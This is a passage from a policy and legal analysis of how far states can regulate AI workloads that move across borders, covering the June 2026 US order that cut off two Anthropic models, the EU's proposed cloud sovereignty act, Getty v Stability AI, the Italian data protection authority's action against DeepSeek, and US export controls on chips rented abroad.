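A US order cut off access to two AI models in a similar way in June 2026. According to Mondaq, a site that carries lawyers' commentary, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals on June 12 from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then two of Anthropic's most capable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

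Customers could not keep access to Anthropic's top-tier models by choosing a European or Asian cloud region. AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The US government did not publish the order, and its legal basis remained uncertain, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* discusses. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

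For 18 days, the US government kept a workload from running in data centres worldwide without asking any host country. It could do this because Anthropic is a US company that does not release its model weights. A customer running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected.

### Israeli recordings in the Netherlands

A workload can also leave its host state before the state decides how to respond. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the material was in the Netherlands.

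The Dutch authorities had the strongest claim over the machines, which were in their territory. If prosecutors suspected a crime, they could have asked a judge for permission to seize or freeze the data. The data protection authority could also have investigated, because the GDPR covers companies that process data through an establishment in the EU even when the people recorded live elsewhere. But Israel might have claimed immunity for military property, and officials would have struggled to seize recordings they did not know about. Microsoft, which ran the servers, said it had not looked at the customer's content.

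The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands within days of the first report. Moving that much in five days would require a sustained rate of about 150 gigabits per second, which is a lot for an office building but not for a large cloud data centre. No Dutch authority is known to have frozen the data before the move.

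Microsoft, meanwhile, opened a review and announced on September 25 that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. It had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records and its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft could therefore disable the services without a court order, but it did so about seven weeks after the data had reportedly been moved. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move the recordings to AWS.

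In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's lead privacy regulator in the EU, to investigate. The commission can still fine Microsoft for what happened on its European servers, but it cannot inspect the recordings if they are now in a country that won't cooperate.

Moving data out of the Netherlands is better evidence for the escape argument than the Dublin case, because it took the data away from a state whose claim depended on the machines being there. The emails in Dublin were always within reach of a state that could give orders to the company holding them.

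### What encryption can protect

Cloud companies routinely encrypt the data they store, but this protects a customer against a court order only if the company does not hold the key and so cannot hand over the data in readable form.

Under one common arrangement, the provider encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key that stays on the customer's premises. To open the file, the provider must send the encrypted key to the customer's key server to be decrypted. If the customer refused, a court that ordered the provider to hand over the file would get only encrypted data, and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt it. A stricter method is to encrypt files before they reach the cloud, which then only stores them.

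A server has to decrypt a prompt before a language model can process it, and the prompt, the KV cache and the answer then sit in memory in readable form. Whoever controls the machine could in principle copy them. In its guidance after Schrems II, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted encrypted storage abroad if a trusted party in Europe kept the keys. But it could not think of an effective technical measure to protect data that a cloud service needs to read when the foreign government's powers go too far.

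Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud operator to read a customer's data while processing it. The processor keeps a protected area of memory that even the operator is not supposed to read, and it issues a signed statement of which software is running there. The customer's key server releases the decryption key only if the statement is correct. Nvidia has offered this on its AI chips since the H100. But the customer has to trust the chipmaker, which is usually American, and the operator still has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with such access could defeat these protections on current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and that this also undermined the guarantees for Nvidia's chips. Methods for computing on data without ever decrypting it are far too slow for a large chatbot.

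No form of encryption would have helped Nayara or the users of Fable 5, whose provider simply stopped serving them.

Some European companies have tried to deal with both kinds of order by running American cloud software themselves. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France with its own staff and machines. A US court could order Google to produce data, but Google would not have it. S3NS still depends on Google for updates, however. If the United States forbade Google to provide them, S3NS could keep its machines running for a while, but the software would become outdated and less secure. Frontier models would be harder to offer this way, because a developer such as Anthropic would have to entrust its weights to the local operator, and a US export order could forbid that.

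### The proposed EU cloud act

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a grading system based on these differences. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require providers to meet one of four "assurance levels" to sell cloud services to public bodies. The table shows what each level requires and, according to Mondaq, the share of existing public-sector workloads that the Commission expects to fall there. The figure for level 3 is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

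| Level | What must be in the EU | Who may control the provider | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines and customer data | Anyone, unless the home country requires early reports of software flaws | About 70% |
| 2 | Also all staff and technical support | A foreign owner, if it cannot get at the data, disrupt the service or impose its country's sanctions | About 20% |
| 3 | As level 2, with staff who are EU citizens | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | About 9% |
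| 4 | As level 3 | EU owners only, with effective control over the software as well | About 1% |

At the first three levels, a public body's data can leave the EU if the body explicitly asks for it, but level 4 has no such exception for sensitive data. Chinese providers would presumably fail the level 1 condition about software flaws, since China requires companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours.

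Providers can declare for themselves that they meet level 1, but the other levels require an independent audit every year. A US company could not qualify for level 3 by setting up a subsidiary in Dublin, because the auditors would trace the subsidiary's shareholders up to the ultimate owners and look for vetoes or commercial ties that give outsiders influence.

Level 2 is the difficult level for US companies. A US-owned provider would have to show that it had prevented US authorities from accessing customer data, which is close to the guarantee that Carniaux could not give. Customer-held keys might satisfy an auditor for stored files, but they would not be enough for a chatbot that has to decrypt prompts to process them, so AI inference could be harder to certify at this level than ordinary storage. The provider would also have to show that no foreign government could disrupt the service,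 which would be hard to do for a US company's model after June 2026.

Levels 3 and 4 are even harder to reach. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, said US companies would struggle to reach the top levels because of the CLOUD Act, according to Quartz (2026). A country can be approved for level 3 only if, among other conditions, it has no measures to make providers disrupt their services. The Commission must withdraw the approval if the country stops meeting the conditions.

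None of the four levels applies to hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips, in which case the United States would keep its control over the supply of those chips.

The level a public body needs would depend on a risk assessment. The higher levels would apply to work that contributes to "the preservation of public order", in sectors such as energy, healthcare, transport and law enforcement, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells expects that some defence and national security work may need level 4.

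The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary. Parliament was working from a draft report when its members set out their aims on November 11, 2026, in Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Ireland holds the Council presidency until the end of the year. Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, argues that Ireland is steering the act towards the big technology firms on which Europe is supposed to become less dependent. Adoption before 2027 is unlikely, according to Mondaq.

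The proposal also drew criticism inside the Commission. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) records a negative second opinion on the study meant to justify the proposal, although the board let the department in charge go ahead.

The US technology industry wants the sovereignty rules scrapped. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the objections of CCIA Europe, a trade association. It argues that the act would exclude trusted companies because of where they are headquartered, and that separate risk assessments by 27 governments would split the single market. It adds that no major technology-producing country meets the conditions for level 3 approval, "including the European Union itself". It would prefer technical security tests that any company could pass. Such tests would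 deal with spying and poor security, but they would reveal little about whether a government can order a provider to stop its service.

CCIA Europe also fears that Article 31 could extend the rules to private companies such as banks. European telecom operators welcome the act but also urge caution about applying its rules to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

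*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), a report co-written with Zuzanna Warso for the European think tank Open Future, finds the act more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market. The public-order condition would keep about 70 per cent of public-sector activity at level 1 without any assessment of whether it needs a higher level, so the minimum could become the maximum in practice. US companies' "sovereign" products could still qualify for level 2. The report also criticises the exclusion of hardware and a gap in the rules on AI training. At levels 2 to 4, foreign companies could not train AI on data generated by using the service, but the ban does not explicitly cover all the data that customers put in.

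The two criticisms can both be true, because US companies could keep most of the public market and still lose nearly all of the most sensitive tenth. That tenth may matter most to a government worried about a sudden cut-off, but a country would also suffer if its ordinary tax offices and schools all lost their software on the same day.

### India's payment rule and Estonia's data embassy

The EU proposal would bind providers that want to sell to the state, whereas a localisation law can bind a private company whoever its customers are. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store their Indian payment data only in India. The bank later clarified that the companies may process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner.

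An AI model that checks payments for fraud could therefore run in Singapore, as long as it stored nothing there. Training a model abroad on years of stored payment data would be much harder to reconcile with the rule.

In July 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because it had not complied with the bank's rule that payment data be stored in the country. The bank lifted the ban in June 2022, after Mastercard complied. India could enforce the rule without foreign help because Mastercard needed the bank's authorisation to operate payments there. The rule ensures that Indian officials can access the data, but it does not stop a US court from ordering Mastercard, a US company, to produce records under its control.

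Estonia wanted almost the reverse, a place abroad where its own authority would continue. After large cyberattacks in 2007, and with Russia next door, its government looked for somewhere to keep copies of essential records, such as the land and population registers, in case it lost control of its own data centres. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Luxembourg hosts them in a state-owned data centre and treats the rooms much like an embassy, so its officials may not enter or search them without Estonia's permission.

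Luxembourg has thus given up by treaty a power that host states normally have. It could still break into the rooms or cut off the electricity, so Estonia relies on a friendly government to keep its word.

A 2018 law in Bahrain lets data that foreign customers store in the country's data centres remain subject to the law of the customer's own country. Saudi Arabia's regulator published a similar draft law in April 2025, aimed at attracting AI data centres. A host country that makes this offer to AI developers gains investment and jobs but gives up the audits that Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought a country with training chips could demand.

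## Models trained abroad and offered at home

Training is the easiest AI workload to send abroad because no user is waiting for it, so it is a good test of whether a workload can escape regulation by moving. A developer that trains its model in a country with lenient rules usually wants customers elsewhere too, and they can download the finished model or use it as a service on foreign servers. The powers of the customer's state then depend largely on whether its law applies where the model is trained or where it is offered. UK copyright law mostly takes the first approach, and the EU's AI Act takes the second.

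### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and other businesses, sued the English company Stability AI in the High Court in London in January 2023. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of Getty's images from the web without permission to train its model Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Getty's figure for the first version was 12 million photos, videos and illustrations, of which 7.3 million were copyright works, according to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*.

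Getty claimed that this copying infringed its copyright, that some of the pictures the model generated also infringed it, and that Stability had brought an unlawful article into the UK by offering the model there. It also claimed trade mark infringement, because some of the pictures carried imitations of its watermarks.

The training claim had a weakness from the start, because UK copyright law forbids unauthorised copying in the UK and the training seems to have happened elsewhere. Joanna Smith, the judge, says in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025) that academics in Germany had designed the model and that Stability gave two of them access over the internet to a cluster of AWS machines outside the UK. Stability asked the court in 2023 to throw out the training claim before trial, but the judge refused, so both sides prepared to argue about where the training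 took place.

Getty dropped its claim about training in June 2025, at the end of the trial, and accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. In a letter of June 20, it said its decision "reflects the impact of oral evidence", according to *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), a later ruling on the court's order. It also dropped the copyright claim about the model's pictures, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The judge therefore never decided where the training happened or whether it would have been lawful in the UK.

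Getty had to prove where the model was trained, although Stability knew far more about the training. By December 2025 each side had spent over £7 million, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). Few photographers could afford that. Getty responded by calling on governments to require more transparency, according to *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib' that fails to create precedent* (Tobitt, 2025).

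The case is weaker evidence that firms train abroad to avoid the law. The academics were already in Germany and the machines belonged to Amazon, so Stability could have ended up training abroad without thinking about UK copyright.

### The model as an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright argument concerned imports. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits a business from importing an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This stops a publisher from printing pirated books in a country that allows it and shipping them to Britain. Getty argued that the same rule covered Stable Diffusion's weights, because making them in the UK would have involved unlawful copying.

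Stability replied that only a physical object could be an "article". Smith disagreed. People kept electronic copies on floppy disks and magnetic tape in 1988 and now often keep them in the cloud, and she saw no reason for the law to protect authors in one case and not the other. She therefore accepted that downloading the weights to a computer in the UK amounts to importing them.

Getty still lost in November 2025, because Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained the copied work at some point. In a 2004 case, a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held a pirated game. The weights of Stable Diffusion never held Getty's pictures, even briefly, because training adjusts the weights in response to the pictures without storing the pictures in them. The full training dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much as the weights of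 the first versions, which fit into 3.44 gigabytes.

Expert witnesses agreed that such models can memorise individual images, but Getty did not claim that this had happened to any of its own images. A claimant who could show that a model had memorised its images might therefore do better than Getty did.

Getty's barrister warned that developers could get round copyright by copying works abroad and bringing the results into the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, answered that Parliament could not have meant the rule to cover a model that is not a copy. Gringras and Righini (2025), in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, concluded that companies training outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it".

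That is true of copyright in the training data, but Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some pictures that Stable Diffusion made for people in the UK carried Getty or iStock watermarks, and the court held Stability, not the user, responsible for them. Smith called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". The findings did not depend on where the model was trained, because trade mark law covers the signs a business uses in the UK.

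Training outside the UK may not avoid copyright law altogether. Smith noted that Getty might have a case in the country where the training happened. Getty Images (2025) filed a new complaint in a US federal court in August 2025, alleging that Stability trained the model in the United States, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright to be appealed* (2025). A developer that wants to avoid such claims would do better to train where the law clearly allows the copying, such as in Japan or Singapore, which have broad copyright exceptions for computer analysis.

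### The appeal and the hosted version

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the point before. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026, the same week Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal still seemed to be pending in early December. The record industry has also warned about offshore training.

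CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that if Getty wins, a model trained overseas on unlicensed works could become an infringing copy when someone brings it into the UK, even if it contains none of those works. Developers who want people in the UK to download their models would then have a reason to respect UK copyright even when training abroad.

A win for Getty would not affect models that stay on foreign servers. Stability also offered Stable Diffusion through a website, DreamStudio. Its users sent a prompt to a machine outside the UK and got back only a picture. Getty accepted that this involved no import, and Smith wrote that providing remote software could never be secondary infringement, the kind at issue in the appeal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that offering the model remotely could give Stability a way around a defeat.

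The import rule would therefore be hardest on developers that publish their weights. A company that kept its model on a server in Ireland and sold British customers access to it could ignore the rule. To close this gap, Parliament would have to attach duties to the sale of AI services in the UK, wherever the servers are.

### The EU AI Act and the place of training

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or whose AI systems produce output that people use there. For example, a Paris employer might send job applications to a contractor outside the EU, which ranks them with an AI system and sends back a list. The contractor has to comply with the Act because the employer uses the system's output in the EU, even though nobody has sold the system there.

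It is unclear how far the rule about output extends. Recital 22, part of the act's introductory text, refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which would presumably exclude an American consultant's report that a client happens to forward to Lyon. The rule covers AI systems, such as chatbots, but not a general-purpose model on its own.

Recital 106 of the EU AI Act addresses copying that takes place abroad, the problem that defeated Getty. Any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever the copying for its training took place. In particular, the provider should respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. The stated aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

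This is less secure than it sounds, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. The binding text, Article 53, requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which is largely territorial, so a developer could argue that its policy need not cover copying in Texas. Even if it lost that argument, any fine would go to public funds, not to the photographer.

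The parts of the act apply from different dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 2 and the bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including the copyright policy | August 2, 2025 |
| The same duties for models on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce these duties | August 2, 2026 |
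| Most duties for high-risk systems, postponed in 2026 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Under its new powers, the Commission can demand documents about training, run its own tests on a model and order a provider to withdraw it from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider earns a lot in Europe, the Commission can therefore learn a good deal about a training run in Texas without sending anyone there or asking the US government for help.

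Copyright owners in the EU may also be able to sue over a model's answers. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot that drew on the publisher's articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2026 an adviser to that court suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, a publisher could sue over an answer that users received in Budapest without having to prove where Google trained the model. Damages should also be easy to collect, because the defendant is Google's Irish subsidiary.

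California and New York also regulate developers regardless of where they train their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The definition does not mention where the machines are. In practice, a developer's office, staff or customers in California give the state's courts authority over it. New York's RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. From January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states can fine OpenAI or Google without foreign help, but a Chinese developer with users in New York and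 no assets in the United States could ignore a fine.

### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025, the free app of the Chinese company DeepSeek suddenly became popular. On January 28 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. On January 30 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

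DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on January 29, after the Garante had asked its questions but before it gave the order, so the order cannot have caused the removal. People who had already installed the app could still use it. The website remained reachable for at least some users, and anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model.

The website was the more serious failure for the Garante, because it continued to send Italians' prompts to China. The weights were less of a problem for data protection, because an Italian company that ran R1 on its own servers would send DeepSeek nothing, and the Garante could inspect those servers. A regulator worried about the model's abilities, or about how DeepSeek had trained it, would be more concerned about the downloads.

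DeepSeek later became more cooperative. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it might invent facts, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and appointed a local representative. The app returned in April with a revised privacy policy. Removing an app may not end the service, but it can lead a company that wants new users to negotiate.

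Clearview AI had much less reason to negotiate. This US company built a face-recognition search engine from photographs collected online, including many of Europeans. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it over €95 million in total. Clearview argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU, and it appears not to have paid.

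### Enforcement through local companies

When a state cannot reach a developer, it can put pressure on the companies that connect the developer with local users. Most of these companies have staff, money or a licence in the country, so they usually obey.

| Local company | What the state can order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Remove the app | The website and apps already installed |
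| Bank or card network | Block payments to the developer | Free services and cryptocurrency |
| Internet provider | Block the website | Access through a VPN |
| Business customer | Stop using the model, or document its use | Private use |
| Site that hosts weights | Take the file down | Copies already made, and foreign sites |

Apple and Google are useful to regulators because almost every phone uses one of their app stores, but a state needs a law that lets it give them orders. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act required them to assess the report but left the decision to them. The UK has a stronger power under its Online Safety Act. If a foreign website ignores the regulator, a court can order payment companies, advertisers, app stores and internet providers to stop dealing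 with it. The UK act deals with harmful content, so it would cover only some AI services.

Blocking payments hurts a developer that relies on subscriptions, but would have had little effect on DeepSeek's free app. Blocking a website can also affect unrelated services, because many sites share network addresses. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated football broadcasts cut off part of Google Drive by mistake. An order to block a chatbot that runs on a large cloud could cause similar damage.

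Business customers may be the most effective of these points of pressure for AI. If a bank uses a foreign model to assess loan applications, its regulator can fine the bank, and the bank's managers will then demand documents from the developer or find another supplier. Regulators used this method against Clearview. Sweden fined its police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could expect heavy fines if they used it. Such fines and warnings helped keep Clearview out of the European market but did not make the company delete Europeans' photographs.

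### Firms that stay away and weights already downloaded

Rules for access to a market affect only developers that want to be in it. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming models that handle both images and text in the EU, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. The licences of several later Llama models do not give companies based in the EU the right to use the models' image features. Even a firm with a huge business in Europe can evidently give up part of the market there for a single product.

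A developer can avoid a state's market rules by not offering its model there, and how much this matters depends on what the rule is for. If the state wants to protect its residents from a carelessly built chatbot, and the developer stays away, most residents are protected, although they lose a product they might have liked. If the state wants developers to pay photographers or test models for dangerous abilities, a developer that stays away can keep doing neither. Market rules also do little about harm that crosses borders. Someone in another country could use a foreign model to attack a French hospital's computers, even if the model's developer had never had a customer in France.

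Most large developers have so far stayed in the European market. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out ways to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign but continued to offer AI services in Europe. The objection is therefore strongest for developers with little European revenue, such as Clearview, and for those that give away their model weights.

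Downloaded weights are harder to regulate because the developer no longer controls them. Smith found that people in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions. If Getty wins its appeal, a court could order Stability to stop distributing the files, but it could not recover the copies people already have. The import rule also exempts private and domestic use, so a hobbyist at home would be free to download the model. The exemption does not cover businesses, so an advertising agency that relied on the weights would risk a claim from Getty.

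The AI Act also requires developers who give away open-weight models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts them from some paperwork and from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. But if a foreign developer earns nothing in Europe, a regulator would have to turn to European companies that use the model in their products or sell access to it. That would not cover a model running on a private laptop.

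None of these measures would affect a developer that trained abroad, wanted no customers in the country and did not release its weights. A government worried about what such a developer was building would have to control something the developer needed for training, such as chips.

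## Export controls and chips rented across borders

The United States is in the best position to control AI through chips, because US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced chips. This gives it a claim to regulate computing even when the building, the operator and the customer are all foreign. It has used that claim mainly to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Many of those companies responded by renting time on the same chips in other countries, which US law generally allowed until November 2026.

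### How US law follows a chip abroad

A chip remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or a new use. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia's best chips and resells them to a firm in Shanghai, the resale is a reexport and needs a US licence, even though neither company is American.

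Many of these chips are made in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States. US rules still cover them because a foreign-made product can count as American if its manufacturer used certain US technology, software or equipment. For advanced computing chips, this applies to every destination (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

A licence can also depend on who owns the buyer. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence to any company whose headquarters or parent is in China, even for chips going to a data centre elsewhere. ByteDance therefore cannot count on buying Nvidia's best chips for its own data centre in Johor.

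US officials cannot inspect that building without Malaysia's consent, but they can stop the next delivery of chips without it. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to send it US technology. If the company expects to buy more chips, this threat passes the strict test of what a state can regulate. The threat is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it wants, because those keep running. But if chips last five years, about a fifth of a large stock of mixed ages needs replacing every year.

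Few other governments have comparable power. The Netherlands and Japan are home to leading makers of chipmaking machines, but France could not stop a training run in Texas by withholding a part. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, a bill in Congress called the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

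### Why renting was not exporting

When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Jakarta, the chip stays in Jakarta. The company sends in data and instructions and gets back results. In January 2009 BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS similarly said that foreigners could use software on a US server without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

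UK copyright law makes nearly the same distinction between moving something across a border and using it remotely. Stability AI's British users did not import anything when they sent prompts to a model on a foreign server, just as Chinese companies did not receive an export when they sent training jobs to a foreign chip.

BIS could have restricted rentals at foreign data centres by attaching conditions to the licences for their chips. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that it had not historically done so. BIS had fewer options for data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to a US company for domestic use is not an export.

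### Chinese companies on foreign chips

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science, according to a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Tan. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips, or $80,000 per chip. Two Gulf companies could buy a newer model for about $29,000 per chip, but Tencent's rent also covers the building, electricity and staff, so the difference does not measure what Tencent paid to get round the sales ban.

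Tan doubts that rentals on INF Tech's scale matter much, because 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. They may be too few to train the largest models of 2026, but DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 older, slower chips. A company with INF Tech's chips could therefore train a very capable model, though perhaps not the best in the world. Larger companies also rent chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

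These rentals are better evidence that firms will move AI work because of a rule than bitcoin mining or Singapore's data centres are. The companies trained models abroad because they could not buy the chips at home. However, as with China's mining ban, they faced a prohibition, and the alternative was to do without the best hardware.

### Hard drives on a flight to Malaysia

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video, which the engineers used to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

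Eighty terabytes is 640,000 gigabits. The flight takes about six and a half hours, or 23,400 seconds, so the data moved at about 27 gigabits per second while the plane was in the air. No hard drive on sale at the time held 80 terabytes, though some retellings give that as the capacity of each of the 60 drives, which would make the rate 1.6 terabits per second.

Copying the data, getting to the airport and unloading the drives also take time. If the whole process took two days, the average rate was about 3.7 gigabits per second. The table compares this with sending the same 80 terabytes over a network.

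| Method | Rate, gigabits per second | Time for 80 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Flight alone | 27 | 6.5 hours |
| Data centre link | 10 | 18 hours |
| Suitcases, door to door | 3.7 | 2 days |
| Fast office line | 1 | 7.4 days |
| Ordinary office line | 0.1 | 74 days |

Carrying the data to Malaysia in suitcases was much faster than sending it over an ordinary office line, but slower than using a good link between data centres. The flight was not physically necessary, and a shortage of network capacity would not have kept the training in China, since the engineers could carry the data out. The flight also gave the United States no new claim to jurisdiction, because carrying Chinese data from Beijing to Malaysia is not a US export. China could have stopped the engineers at the airport, and Malaysia could have inspected the servers, but neither is known to have objected.

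### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its approach with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Legally, the rule still controls the movement or use of the chip, but the rental triggers the licence requirement.

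Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and a B200 scores about 36,000. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's reported rental was about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's was about 45 times.

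Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s for local customers and later wanted to rent 800 of them to a firm in Shanghai. The 800 chips exceed the threshold, so the company would need a US licence even though the chips would not move. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export. The threshold also applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres.

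Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future exports because the United States cannot switch off the machines already in Indonesia, but can block exports of their replacements.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. A data centre that rents chips to ByteDance may therefore have to know whether ByteDance is using them to recommend videos or to train a language model. Tan reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, although they technically can.

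It is still unclear whether the older rentals were legal. Tan called them "perfectly legal" in May 2026, but in the new rule BIS made what Morrison Foerster describes as "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements. The rule appears not to cover chips in the United States that a Chinese company rents, because those chips have not been exported.

Whether the United States uses its power also depends on diplomacy. Export controls are the Commerce Department's job, but Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A few days earlier, the Treasury secretary had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms. ABC News' *Trump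 administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over the rental itself, whether the chip is in Jakarta or Virginia. Under the bill, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The person must know that the access is remote, or be negligent in not knowing, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

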